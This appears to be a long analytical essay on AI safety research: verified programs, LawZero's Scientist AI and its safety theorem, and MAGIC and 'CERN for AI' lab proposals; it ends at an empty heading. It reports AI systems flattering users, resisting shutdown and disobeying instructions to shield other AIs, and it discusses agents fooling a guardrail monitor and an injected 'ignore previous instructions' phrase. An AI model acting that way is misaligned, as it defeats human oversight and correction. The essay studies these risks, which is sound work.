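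Attackers may bypass verified code. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026), AI agents proved that parts of a widely used compression library never touch memory they shouldn't, and people approved every change to the specifications. The best-known attack on that library, in 2024, exploited its build and release process, so these proofs would not have prevented the attack. CyberScoop reports that Apple engineers who verified some of the company's cryptography concluded that proof works best together with ordinary testing.

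### Which work could become verified programs

Today's models do many jobs that an ordinary program could take over, and many that nobody knows how to specify. A useful way to tell them apart is to ask whether someone could write a precise rule for separating good answers from bad ones before seeing any answers.

| Work | What a proof could cover | What would remain unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Reading files and network messages | The program accepts only correctly formed data | Whether the data is true |
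| Calculating wages or taxes | The amounts follow the written rules | Whether the rules express the law correctly |
| Planning deliveries | The plan visits every address and overloads no vehicle | Whether traffic will be as expected |
| Translating or summarising | The output has the right format and length | Whether it keeps the meaning |
| Conversation, advice and open-ended judgement | The program never takes certain listed actions | Whether the answer is wise, kind or useful |

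The first kind of work is already practical. Lahiri describes an AI system that has produced verified programs for reading 20 standard network formats. The obstacle for the last two kinds is the missing rule, which replacing the neural network with ordinary code would not supply. A verified program for recognising cats, for example, would need a definition of a cat in terms of pixels.

Many products combine both kinds of work. Nobody can specify what it means for a bank's chatbot to understand a customer's request, but a verified program could make the payment. The customer would be guaranteed that the payment follows the rules, but not that the chatbot understood the request. This resembles the division in CaMeL, except that the proof would cover the payment itself as well as permission to make it.

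Tegmark and Omohundro expected verified programs to replace neural networks in most powerful systems. People would then have to give up most of what they use language models for, unless programs could eventually do that work too.

### Does more capable AI give up more of its knowledge?

To turn a network's knowledge into a program, either the network can write down what it knows, as a scientist might, or another AI system can study its weights and translate them into code. Tegmark and Omohundro worried that the first approach might require AI as capable as people, which some researchers think would come too late for safety. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) is more optimistic, conjecturing that the share of a network's knowledge that people can extract grows with the network's intelligence. He points out that cats can't write programs, while people can turn a modest part of what they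 know into code.

Tegmark gave no measurements. The vericoding results offer some indirect support, since GPT-5.4 turned far more specifications into verified programs than GPT-5.4-mini did. But the benchmark measures how well a model writes programs from specifications, not how much of its knowledge ends up in them. A better model could even express more knowledge as code but a smaller share of what it has learned. If one model has learned 100 things and can express 20 of them as code, and a better one has learned 1,000 and can express 100, the better model expresses five times as much, but its share is 10% instead of 20%.

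Having an AI write down what it knows as a program may be easier than explaining how its network works. When Claude explained how it added 36 and 59, it misdescribed what its network did, but the schoolbook method it gave is correct, and a programmer could easily verify it. A program can use a different method from the network's as long as it meets the specification. This helps with arithmetic, where a good method already exists, but nobody has a comparable method for judging whether a joke will offend someone. The other approach, reading the weights, depends on explaining the network completely, which researchers have so far done only for tiny networks.

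A consortium could test the conjecture by choosing tasks that people can score but not fully specify, such as translation or weather forecasting, and asking successive models to write programs for them. A size limit would stop a model from copying a neural network into the code. If the programs came closer to the models' own scores with each generation, the conjecture would gain support. The programs would not come with proofs that they translate well, but people could still read them and prove simpler properties.

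Verified versions of widely used software don't depend on the answer. ARIA already funds tools and security projects of this kind, and the experts surveyed for *AI Security Priorities* ranked formal verification of security properties as their ninth most important priority. At $5 a line, proofs for a million lines of well-specified code would cost about $5 million. Writing and reviewing the specifications would cost extra, and might well cost more than the proofs, since few people can do it. A consortium could hire those people jointly and publish their work. DeepMind's Signal project is a useful precedent. Its agents wrote a formal description of Arm processor instructions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, and other teams can build on it to verify other programs for Arm processors.

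## LawZero's Scientist AI: a new design with a safety theorem

Verified programs cannot take over work for which nobody can write a precise rule. For such work, the non-profit LawZero wants to build a new kind of neural network, Scientist AI, that would estimate how likely a statement in ordinary language is to be true. The network could help to judge harms that have no formula by estimating the probability of statements such as "this action will injure someone". *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) first set out the design. In July 2026 LawZero's founder, Yoshua Bengio, and 15 co-authors followed with *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which had support from ARIA among others. Its theorem puts an upper limit on the probability of training a dangerous network, but that limit is the product of two numbers that nobody has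 measured.

### Why imitation and rewards might produce unwanted goals

In his September 2026 post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio argues that imitating human text and learning from rewards can each give a model goals that nobody chose. People write to persuade, win or protect themselves, and a network that reproduces their writing also reproduces patterns that serve those goals. After reinforcement learning ends, the network keeps behaving as if the rewards were still coming. If the reward is human approval, flattery is often rewarded more than an unwelcome truth. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* also attributes flattery to efforts to make models please their users.

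Some goals are also useful for achieving almost any other goal. A system can't finish a task if someone switches it off, so one that is good at finding ways to finish tasks may resist being switched off, even though nobody rewarded it for that. Bengio's team calls this "implicit agency", meaning goal-directed behaviour that the designers did not specify and may not be able to detect from the system's answers.

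In an April 2026 interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio mentioned AI systems that had disobeyed instructions to protect other AI systems from shutdown. Rewards don't obviously explain this, because protecting another system does little to help a system complete its own task. Imitation of people might explain it, since people often protect others like themselves. Bengio presents such explanations as hypotheses, and this one is plausible. Researchers could test it by comparing the same model before and after reinforcement learning.

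### Separating claims from facts

Scientist AI would learn from much the same text as other models, but software would first put every record into one of two forms, a "communication act" or a fact. Most text would become communication acts, which record that a particular source said something at a particular time. For example, it is true that the Flat Earth Society's website said in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, although the claim is false. Only direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements would be recorded as facts.

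The main network, the Predictor, takes a context *x* and a statement *y* and produces *Q*(*y* | *x*), its estimate of the probability that *y* is true if *x* is true. The goal of training is for *Q* to match *P*<sub>*n*</sub>(*y* | *x*), the Bayesian posterior given the *n* records in the data. The prior used for this posterior favours explanations with short descriptions.

Whenever a source claims X, training must consider "X is true" as one possible reason for the claim. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drug has a 50% chance of working. The manufacturer would praise it with probability 90% whether or not it works, so an advertisement leaves the chance at 50%. An independent laboratory would report a benefit with probability 80% if the drug works and 20% if it doesn't. A favourable report from the laboratory raises the chance to

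(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

A network that only imitated text would learn from both documents to write that the drug works.

For harder questions, a second component called the Explainer proposes statements that might be relevant, such as a possible mechanism for the drug. The Predictor estimates the probability of each, and the system averages over several sets of statements. This resembles the written reasoning of current models, except that every step is a claim with a probability that people can inspect.

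On subjects such as psychology or politics, the data contain many claims and few established facts. The Predictor would have to learn the factual form from mathematics, computer programs and science, and then apply it to these other subjects. Bengio's team assumes it can do this and says experiments should test the assumption. If it fails, Bengio expects the Predictor to be uncertain, giving probabilities far from 0 and 1. That would be better than overconfidence, but according to the paper, a Predictor with limited training can still be overconfident on some questions. The paper's accuracy results also depend on the assumption that *Q* approaches *P*<sub>*n*</sub> on the questions people ask, and they don't establish how fast.

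### Training that ignores the effects of answers

The training objective is zero only when the Predictor's answers equal *P*<sub>*n*</sub>, and the data stay fixed throughout training. The process may not reward, penalise or select a network because of the effects of its answers, so developers may not choose between saved versions by comparing how they performed after release. If developers later observe an answer's effects, they can add them as ordinary records to a larger dataset for a new training run.

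This rule addresses an old problem with "oracle" AI, which only answers questions. If developers reward an oracle for accurate predictions over time, it can earn more reward by changing the world. For example, it might give a false answer that leads people to buy it more computers or makes later events easier to predict. Training on past records removes this incentive because the oracle's answers can't change past events.

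Bengio's team calls the property consequence invariance and defines it through symmetry. If future outcomes that were equally likely under the starting beliefs are swapped, an invariant predictor's answers must swap in the same way, so the predictor cannot favour one of those outcomes over another.

In the paper's example, a number moves one step left or right at a time, and the published forecast influences the direction. Swapping left and right also swaps +5 and −5. If an invariant predictor's forecasts push the number towards +5 from one position, they must push it equally hard towards −5 from the mirrored position, so the predictor can't steer the number to +5 from every position. It could still steer the number to 0, which is its own mirror image. The protection depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which the paper doesn't analyse. The rule applies to the training process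 and doesn't guarantee that every trained network is invariant.

Forecasts can affect events even without a hidden goal. Suppose a published probability *q* of a bank run makes the actual probability 0.1 + 0.8*q*. Only one forecast is then correct after publication:

*q* = 0.1 + 0.8*q*, so *q* = 0.5.

An election forecast that voters follow might have several such solutions, and choosing one would influence the result. In the design, ordinary software around the Predictor makes this choice using written rules that people can audit.

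### Withholding risky answers

The surrounding software also contains a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, the guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the probability of a harmful event *H*, compared with giving no answer. People describe *H* in ordinary language, a major difference from ARIA's original gatekeeper, which needed a mathematical specification. If a description of harm has several possible meanings, the Predictor should take the dangerous ones into account, which makes the guardrail more cautious.

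The guardrail measures risk in log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Suppose the probability of harm is one in a million without the answer and one in 100,000 with it. The answer then raises the log-odds by about 2.3 (ln 10), so a guardrail with a threshold of 1 withholds it.

Small increases can add up. If 20 answers each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.5 and the effects accumulate, the total increase is 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000. The design therefore has a second limit, *A*<sub>safe</sub>, for everything the system releases. Developers must check or assume that even a perfect Predictor would stay within it. They must also ensure that silence is safe, which it would not be for a system that warns people of gas leaks.

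### The theorem

A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of *H* by more than *A*<sub>safe</sub>, compared with never answering. The ideal posterior *P*<sub>*n*</sub> provides the probabilities for this comparison, so a danger that the posterior misses does not count. The theorem says that at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C*<sub>bad</sub> × *R*<sub>shell</sub>.

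Both terms refer to loss bands, which are groups of networks with nearly the same training error:

- *R*<sub>shell</sub> is the largest share of dangerous networks in any loss band when developers set the weights at random, before training.
- *C*<sub>bad</sub> is the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a band.

The proof is short. In each band, the share of dangerous networks is at most *R*<sub>shell</sub> before training, and training multiplies that share by at most *C*<sub>bad</sub>, so the share after training is at most *C*<sub>bad</sub> × *R*<sub>shell</sub>. Because this limit holds in every band, it also holds for the average over the bands, however often training ends in each one.

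The following numbers are illustrative. If *R*<sub>shell</sub> is 10<sup>−9</sup> and *C*<sub>bad</sub> is 1,000, the probability of a dangerous Predictor is at most 10<sup>−6</sup>, or one in a million. If *C*<sub>bad</sub> is 10<sup>8</sup>, the limit is 0.1. If *C*<sub>bad</sub> is above 10<sup>9</sup>, the limit exceeds 1 and the theorem gives no information, since no probability can be greater than 1. The strength of the safety claim therefore depends entirely on these two numbers.

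### Why the two numbers might be small

Bengio's team argues that *R*<sub>shell</sub> is tiny because serious harm needs many coordinated mistakes. Their example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Suppose that harming 100 healthy users takes 100 wrong safety judgements for each, and that 1% of networks make any given mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the share of networks that make all 10,000 is

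0.01<sup>10,000</sup> = 10<sup>−20,000</sup>.

The paper calls this a heuristic, and the theorem does not assume independence. Independence describes neural networks poorly because one set of weights produces all the answers. A single error, such as treating a certain tone of conversation as harmless, could cause thousands of wrong judgements. If 1% of networks made that error and it was enough to cause the harm, *R*<sub>shell</sub> would be at least 1%.

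The paper's geometric argument has a similar weakness. A network's errors on a million questions can be represented as an arrow in a space with a million dimensions. If 10,000 of the questions concern the harm and the arrow points in a random direction, about 1% of its squared length falls on those questions. If danger required 2%, the paper's formula would put the chance of reaching it below 10<sup>−800</sup>, because such departures from the average are extremely rare in so many dimensions. But training and network design make some directions far more common than others. The paper acknowledges that the argument could fail if harmful errors lie in the common directions.

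The argument for a small *C*<sub>bad</sub> is that nothing in training pushes towards dangerous networks. They could become more common only by accident, for instance if a feature that training favours happens to be more common in dangerous networks. This is a good reason to expect a smaller *C*<sub>bad</sub> than if training rewarded real-world results, but it doesn't show whether *C*<sub>bad</sub> is nearer 1,000 or 10<sup>8</sup>.

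### Could anyone measure them?

According to *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, nobody can directly compute either number in practice. One difficulty is that the networks in the important loss bands are as accurate as a well-trained one. Randomly set weights almost never produce such a network, so researchers can't sample these bands by drawing weights at random. Even if they could, under the 3/*n* rule they would have to test about 3 billion networks, and find every one safe, to support a limit of 10<sup>−9</sup> with 95% confidence.

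The assumptions are easier to disprove than to prove. The paper suggests that researchers train many networks, look for dangerous ones within a narrow loss band, and reject a claimed small value of *R*<sub>shell</sub> if they find many. Methods from statistical physics for estimating the frequency of rare states might help. To test *C*<sub>bad</sub>, researchers could check whether quantities that steer training, such as the size of weight updates, predict which networks are dangerous. A consortium could run these tests cheaply on thousands of small Predictors, using a mild stand-in for harm. The results might not carry over to large networks, but they could reveal a bad assumption before anyone spends billions.

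Bengio told 80,000 Hours that such a system would have an astronomically small chance of achieving a difficult and harmful goal. The theorem supports this claim only if both numbers are small enough. LawZero (2026) was more careful in its July press release, describing the work as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

The paper also has a simpler result that doesn't need *C*<sub>bad</sub> or *R*<sub>shell</sub>. If the Predictor approaches *P*<sub>*n*</sub> as computing power grows, and a system using *P*<sub>*n*</sub> itself would be safe, then the real system becomes safe in the limit. But the result gives no figure for a network of any particular size.

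### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem covers one danger, a Predictor that develops harmful goals of its own. The table lists problems the theorem does not cover, with an example of each.

| Outside the theorem | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Misuse | A criminal uses accurate predictions to plan a crime |
| Hostile inputs | An attacker words a question so that the Predictor underestimates a danger |
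| Honest mistakes | The Predictor has too little data and misjudges a drug's side effects |
| Hazards the data do not reveal | Nobody has recorded that two chemicals react violently |
| Agents built on the Predictor | A program uses the Predictor's answers to choose actions |
| Several Predictors at once | Each stays within its limit, but their combined effect does not |
| Slanted data | Someone selects records so that even the correct posterior leads to harm |

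The design might partly protect against some hostile inputs. If a web page contains "ignore previous instructions", the software records that someone wrote those words and does not treat them as an order. An attacker could still target the software that prepares the data.

The largest missing piece is the software that prepares the data. The paper states what the preparation must achieve but gives no finished algorithm, although both the accuracy and the safety arguments depend on correctly prepared data. In the interview, Bengio agreed with a suggestion that existing language models could label who said what, when and where. A few random labelling errors would probably do little damage, but a consistent bias in those models would be more serious because it would affect the data from which the Predictor is supposed to learn honesty. A consortium could have several unrelated models label the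 same records and pay people to examine the disagreements.

### Hidden goals and hidden knowledge

Even if training rewards only good predictions, a network might develop an inner optimiser, which is an internal search process with its own goal. Bengio's team replies that the theorem applies however such a process arises. To cause the harm, the network would have to underestimate danger on many questions in a coordinated way. Those answers would differ from *P*<sub>*n*</sub> and so count as errors in training. The team argues that this pattern is rare among networks with the same total error.

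The reply therefore depends on the same two unmeasured numbers. The penalty could also be very small. If the harmful errors affected only one in a million training questions, correcting them would hardly change the total. To reduce this problem, the design requires training to give a minimum weight to questions about harm, but the important cases could still be a tiny fraction of those questions.

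Another worry is that a network may contain information that its answers do not reflect, as when Claude misdescribed how it had added two numbers. Scientist AI would have to write its explanations as statements in ordinary language, and the probabilities of those statements would affect its final answer. An explanation that sounded good but did not help to predict the data would therefore reduce accuracy in training. People could also question the system about any statement in the explanation.

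This helps only with knowledge that the network can express in words. Bengio's team accepts that other knowledge could stay hidden in the weights, which leaves the problem only partly solved. They argue that the safety theorem doesn't require a full solution, because hidden knowledge is dangerous only if it leads to coordinated wrong answers about harm.

### Criticism from outside

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post about the earlier version of the design, argues that good advice can be dangerous even if the adviser has no goals. Someone might ask how to cure cancer and receive a plan that includes building an AI agent to do it. The guardrail should withhold such a plan if the Predictor recognises the danger, but it checks only for harms that people have described. The theorem does not cover what users do with the answers the guardrail releases.

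The post also argues that nobody can learn cause and effect from passive data without causal assumptions or experiments. For example, ice-cream sales and drownings rise together because both depend on the weather. One commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes generally come before effects. The post's author answered that such a system would only organise existing human knowledge. This seems too pessimistic, since the data can include results from other people's experiments, and Bengio suggests using the Predictor to identify the most informative new experiment. Still, AI systems that run their own experiments might learn faster, which would put Scientist AI at a disadvantage.

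Another objection is that a model trained on human text will reproduce the characters and motives in it. LawZero tries to prevent this by separating claims from facts, but experiments are needed to show whether this works in a large network.

Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, reports that critics also expect the design to be less solid in practice and fear that it will come too late. Bengio thinks Scientist AI could be more capable than current models because it would reason more carefully about causes. Wiblin doubted this, because companies would presumably invest in the method if it were better. Bengio replied that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that competition keeps companies mostly focused on small improvements to what they already do. The paper is now out, so the companies' response will be better evidence of the method's merits than it was in April.

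### From guardrail to agent

LawZero first plans to use Scientist AI to monitor agents that other companies have built. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, Scientist AI would estimate the risk of actions by systems such as Claude and Gemini and block any action whose risk exceeds a threshold. This would be useful because the monitor would not share the agent's training method or, presumably, its faults.

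However, this use exposes the Predictor to hostile inputs, which the theorem does not cover. Bengio accepts that a sufficiently capable agent, trained separately, could find actions that the guardrail wrongly classifies as safe. To make this harder, LawZero wants the Predictor to report how reliable its estimate is, so that the guardrail can reject an action when the estimate is unreliable.

The longer-term plan is to turn the Predictor itself into an agent. Software could use the Predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal without causing harm, then choose the best one. If the same network both proposes actions and estimates their danger, developers can control how it learns both tasks and keep the agent from taking actions whose risk is uncertain. Bengio says similar mathematics will provide similar guarantees, but the July paper leaves agents to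 future work.

### Funding, experiments and schedule

Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reported that it had $30 million in funding and more than a dozen researchers. Early backers included the Future of Life Institute, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences. Be Giant, a Canadian publication, reports launch funding of $40 million, which is probably the same money in Canadian dollars, since US$30 million was then worth about C$41 million. According to Bengio, total philanthropic funding had reached about US$35 million by April 2026.

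Government money has since replaced philanthropy as the main source. The C$300 million from Canada and Germany is a maximum, according to LawZero (2026). TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*, a Polish news report, gives Canada's share as C$150 million and Germany's as €100 million (slightly more than C$160 million). The money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computers in Canada. BetaKit reports that LawZero chose to be a non-profit partly to protect itself from market and government pressure. Its independence from government now matters more, because two governments could provide most of its budget.

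In the interview, Bengio described two kinds of experiment. In one, LawZero would train small models, with fewer than about 10 billion weights, from scratch and compare each with an ordinary open model of the same size, trained on the same data, to see which is more honest and more capable. In the other, it would further train a larger existing model with the new objective and data. This second approach costs much less and should produce a more capable system, but the mathematical guarantee would not apply because it requires training from scratch.

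In LawZero's early work, training open models a little further on almost anything lowered their scores on standard tests. Bengio suspects that the models' developers had fitted them too closely to those tests. A lower score after LawZero's training might therefore not mean that a model had lost any real ability, so LawZero needs new tests to measure capability.

LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant. Bengio expects the early versions to be rough and to fail to meet some of the theorem's conditions. Even without a guarantee, they could show whether the method makes models more honest.

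### The cost of a full-sized version

Bengio thinks hundreds of millions of dollars are enough for a convincing demonstration, but that a full-scale model trained from scratch would cost billions. The Canadian and German money is far less than that and must also cover salaries and offices, so LawZero could not train a leading model without another large funder.

The computing power a guardrail would need is less clear. At the launch, Bengio said it must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, according to TRT World. In 2026 he suggested it could need less computing power because it would specialise in predicting harm. If it has to match the agent, developers would need to train two leading models instead of one, roughly doubling the computing power required.

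There is also a case for spending the money on improving current methods instead. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin described the view that such improvements might cut the risk of disaster from 50% to 10%, in which case eliminating the remaining 10% would be worth only a quarter as much. Bengio answered that both kinds of work can be pursued, and that relying on a single approach would be foolish when nobody knows which will succeed. This is a strong argument for funding the small experiments, which cost little by industry standards, but a weaker one for spending billions before those experiments have results.

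### Bengio's case for government support

Bengio argues for public money because he regards safety as a global public good, which no company has enough reason to pay for alone. A company that delays a product for safety can lose its place to a rival, and a country that restricts its own companies may fear falling behind other countries. If a safe method worked as well as the current one, companies could adopt it without losing ground, and governments could more easily regulate those that refused.

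Bengio would prefer a coalition of countries to fund and control the most advanced systems, possibly with companies doing some of the work. Members would agree to develop AI safely, share its benefits and not use it to dominate others, and would verify that everyone complied. He suggests starting with democracies and eventually including the rest of the world. A coalition also addresses a danger the theorem leaves out, which is that even an honest AI system could help whoever controls it take power. Bengio thinks such a takeover may now be more likely than an accidental loss of control.

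Wiblin objected that the member governments, which have armies while companies do not, might together oppress other countries, or that one of them might seize control. Bengio replied that the agreement would need clear commitments, and that one bad member would find it harder to take over if ten governments shared decisions. He did not claim this was guaranteed to work.

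## Proposals for a single international laboratory: MAGIC and a CERN for AI

The coalition that Bengio describes would need an institution to do the work. One proposal, made by Hausenloy and colleagues in 2023, is the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that could do most kinds of mental work as well as people. MAGIC would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop advanced AI.

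The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, has instead proposed a laboratory that would compete with private developers. It calls this a "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory near Geneva whose member states pool money and expertise to build particle accelerators. According to Chatham House, this pooling made research possible on a scale that no single country could have reached.

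### MAGIC

MAGIC would have four characteristics:

- It would be exclusive. Training a model with more than a set amount of computing power would be illegal everywhere else.
- It would be safety-focused. Its researchers would work on both successors and repair.
- It would be secure. Its computers would have no connection to the internet, each scientist would know only part of the research, and anyone who leaked secrets could go to prison.
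- It would be collective. States would create it by treaty, and all members would share the benefits.

The researchers would start with the largest current models, which in 2023 meant GPT-4. They would try to build an equally capable system that was provably safe before moving on to more capable ones. If they couldn't prove a system safe, they would stop building and wait for new evidence. Three years later, nobody has proved that any system with GPT-4's range of abilities is safe, so a laboratory that followed this rule might still be at the first stage. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that there is little evidence yet for safer architectures. They give few details of how to bound existing models, but containment software such as CaMeL suggests that this could produce results much sooner than building new ones.

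Safety research could also backfire. Suppose MAGIC found a way to get the same abilities from a much smaller network, which would be easier to check. Anyone who learned the method could apply it to the largest networks and make them more powerful. Hausenloy and colleagues would therefore have MAGIC vet research before sharing it, even with member countries. They accept that secrecy and a single site could slow the work, and suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as a compromise.

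### Enforcing the monopoly

Member governments would enforce the ban by controlling computing power, because large numbers of specialised chips are easier to find than code or data. They would require cloud-computing companies to block training runs above the limit. They would also track advanced chips and refuse to export them, or chipmaking equipment, to countries that did not join or broke the rules.

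*Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposes a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations per training run. MAGIC, or a regulator it approved, would supervise runs between a lower "danger" threshold and this limit, and smaller runs would need no supervision. Governments would also be able to halt training or withdraw a model in an emergency, and would practise this in drills.

Juijn, Pataki and colleagues write in *CERN for AI* (2024) that training GPT-4 took about 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The limit would therefore have ruled out even that model. They expected the giant computing clusters planned for 2028 to 2030 to train models with 10<sup>29</sup> to 10<sup>30</sup> operations, which is 100,000 to a million times the limit. The ban already looked drastic in 2023, and it would now require companies to give up far more.

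The limit would also have to fall over time, as Hausenloy and colleagues plan, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. If the computation needed fell to a third every year, then after five years a run at an unchanged limit would produce a model that would originally have taken 3<sup>5</sup> = 243 times as much computation. The falling limit would eventually apply to universities and small companies, which are much harder to monitor than a few enormous data centres.

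A ban on training would not remove the models people already use, including downloaded copies of open models. MAGIC would therefore still need to work on existing systems even if every country obeyed the ban.

### A laboratory that would compete with companies

Juijn and colleagues wrote their report for the Centre for Future Generations. They put the cost of a CERN for AI at €30 billion to €35 billion over three years. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *EU needs a CERN moment*, that is a third of the European Union's entire seven-year research fund, Horizon Europe. Their detailed estimate comes to €31.5 billion:

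| Item | Cost over three years |
|---|---|
| 200,000 Nvidia GB200 "superchips", at €65,000 each | €13 billion |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | €6.5 billion |
| Connections between chips | €5 billion |
| 3,000 staff, at an average of €500,000 a year | €4.5 billion |
| Energy | €1.5 billion |
| Maintenance and administration | €1 billion |

Each superchip contains two AI chips, so the laboratory would have 400,000. The eight European public supercomputers that Juijn and colleagues counted had about 32,000 between them, mostly older models. The laboratory would spread its chips over no more than five sites, because chips that train a model together must exchange data very quickly. This would disappoint some member states, which would each like their own data centre.

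The purchase was meant to make the laboratory competitive by 2026, so the estimate is already out of date. Even in early 2025, the laboratory's three-year budget would have covered about five months of Microsoft's planned infrastructure spending. Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion that year, according to *Building CERN for AI*, the second report by the think tank Centre for Future Generations. The think tank replies that the Chinese company DeepSeek did well with relatively modest resources, and that new training methods give newcomers a chance to compete.

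Juijn and colleagues want Europe to fund between three and ten research programmes on neglected ideas rather than copy the American companies, which have more experience and better equipment. Their examples include interpretability, systems that reason in ways people can follow, combinations of neural networks with formal logic, and ARIA's work on provable safety. The laboratory could also train ordinary large models, to earn money and to use as parts of other systems.

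According to the second report, perhaps only a tenth of the programmes will reach their goals. If each has an independent 10% chance of success, three programmes give a 27% chance of at least one success, and ten give 65%. A laboratory with only a few programmes would therefore probably produce no breakthrough. This is a good reason for a large budget, but the same money could support several smaller laboratories.

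The Centre for Future Generations would reserve at least 25% of the laboratory's computing and staff budget for basic research, because it fears that the money would otherwise shift to work with quick results. The rest of the budget would pay for training large models, applications and hardware. One of the Centre's three examples of basic research is "bounded and verifiable architectures", meaning neural networks with mathematical guarantees. If a third of the 25% went to research on these architectures, it would receive about €2.6 billion over three years, more than ten times what Canada and Germany have promised LawZero.

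Outside teams would do much of the open research, and in-house teams would handle large models and sensitive work. The first members would be EU countries and close partners, including Britain, Switzerland and Canada. The Centre for Future Generations suggests in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* that members hold shares and receive dividends from models the laboratory sells.

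A European association of AI laboratories attributes CERN's success partly to its independence from industry and its purely public funding, according to Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words*. The AI laboratory, by contrast, would get some of its funding from private partners and would need products that customers want, so it might face some of the commercial pressure it was supposed to escape.

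### What people mean by a "CERN for AI"

The researcher Gary Marcus first proposed a CERN for AI publicly in 2017, at a conference in Geneva, according to GCSP, a security-policy centre there. Since then people have used the name for very different things. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a 2026 forum post, cites the Simon Institute's count of 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects. Some would create a public alternative to commercial laboratories, and others would test models, secure computing power for Europe or jointly build the most advanced systems.

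RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) distinguishes five concepts for such an organisation and finds no consistent view of its form, function or purpose. It suggests assessing each concept with Porter's five forces, a business-strategy tool for analysing an organisation's rivals, possible newcomers, substitutes, suppliers and customers. RAND reasons that this can show which concepts would deliver the most value and what would make them hard to coordinate.

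The Centre for Future Generations' laboratory would have several competitive weaknesses. Its rivals already have more chips and experience, and a company with few resources, such as DeepSeek, can enter the market. Customers could use a repaired version of an existing model instead, or leave at any time for a better model. About 40% of the budget would go on one type of chip, for which Nvidia has few competitors. MAGIC would remove most of the competition through a law that someone would have to enforce.

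A laboratory that published specifications, proof tools and tests would do better, because it wouldn't have to compete for customers. Companies could even become its main users. This favours smaller, less glamorous versions of a consortium.

### The missing plan

The policy researcher Miles Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, supports a CERN for AI but thinks the biggest obstacle is the lack of a detailed plan. Such a plan would have to show why companies and countries would want to join. His own version has four steps:

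1. Countries and companies jointly develop highly secure chips and data centres.
2. They pool their safety research and agree how to make AI more capable without losing control of it.
3. They combine computing power and expertise to build systems well beyond human ability.
4. They distribute the benefits, partly by giving the world access to weaker versions.

Security comes first because thieves could otherwise steal whatever the project built. A project far ahead of its rivals could also slow down to deal with a safety problem without losing its lead. In the second step, companies would test one another's models. They seldom do this now, although some of the best experts work for competitors. This step could be useful even if the later ones never happened.

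Brundage admits that the project could become a huge, ineffective bureaucracy, and recommends deciding in advance how to close it down. He doesn't know what to do about military AI. A single project could also concentrate power dangerously, so he proposes that many countries, and perhaps randomly chosen citizens, take part in the major decisions, even if the computers are all in one place. Countries might join to gain access to advanced AI or to avoid the cost of an arms race, and companies might join if they feared strict regulation or nationalisation.

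The Centre for Future Generations' second report fills some of the gaps with proposals on management, membership and law. The plans for MAGIC are much less complete, since Hausenloy and colleagues explicitly do not address whether states would agree to the ban.

### A safe system that few people use

Even a laboratory that built a perfectly safe system would reduce risk only if the system displaced dangerous ones. A simple model assumes that harm is proportional to use:

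total risk = (use of system 1 × risk per use) + (use of system 2 × risk per use) + …

If existing models have all the use today, call the total risk 100%. The table shows what remains after different changes.

| Change | Remaining risk |
|---|---|
| A perfectly safe successor takes 10% of use | 90% |
| A perfectly safe successor takes half of use | 50% |
| A repair halves the risk of every existing model | 50% |
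| A repair halves the risk of models with 80% of use | 60% |
| A safe successor takes 10% of use and a repair halves the risk of the rest | 45% |

In this model, a modest repair that every company adopts is as good as a perfect successor with half the market. If people use the successor only for new tasks and keep using the old models as before, the risk stays at 100%.

Juijn and colleagues acknowledge that slightly worse products may find almost no users in a market where the winner takes most of the business. The best reply is that some customers would pay for reliability. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that valuable industries need control over AI tools and confidence in them before using them widely. This is plausible for hospitals or power grids, where a mistake costs far more than the software, but less so for everyday chatbots, which many people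 already use despite their errors.

The model works for harms that grow with use, such as bad medical advice. It fails when one system can cause a catastrophe by itself. Suppose ten developers each have a system with a 5% chance of causing one, and the chances are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 40%.

If one developer switches to a perfectly safe system, the chance falls only to 37%, even if that developer wins 90% of all customers, as long as the other nine developers keep running their systems. A safe system could still reduce the danger by helping to defend against the others, for example by finding and repairing weaknesses in software.

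MAGIC's exclusivity is meant to solve this problem. If the other developers stopped and MAGIC's own system had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be 1%. If one secret project escaped detection and had the usual 5% chance, the total would be about 6%, still far below 40%. Enforcement would therefore be worthwhile even if it were imperfect. These figures assume that the laboratory is much safer than the companies it replaces, which depends on the technical progress described in earlier sections. They also leave out the danger that whoever controlled the only advanced AI would misuse it.

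### Is research or enforcement the bottleneck?

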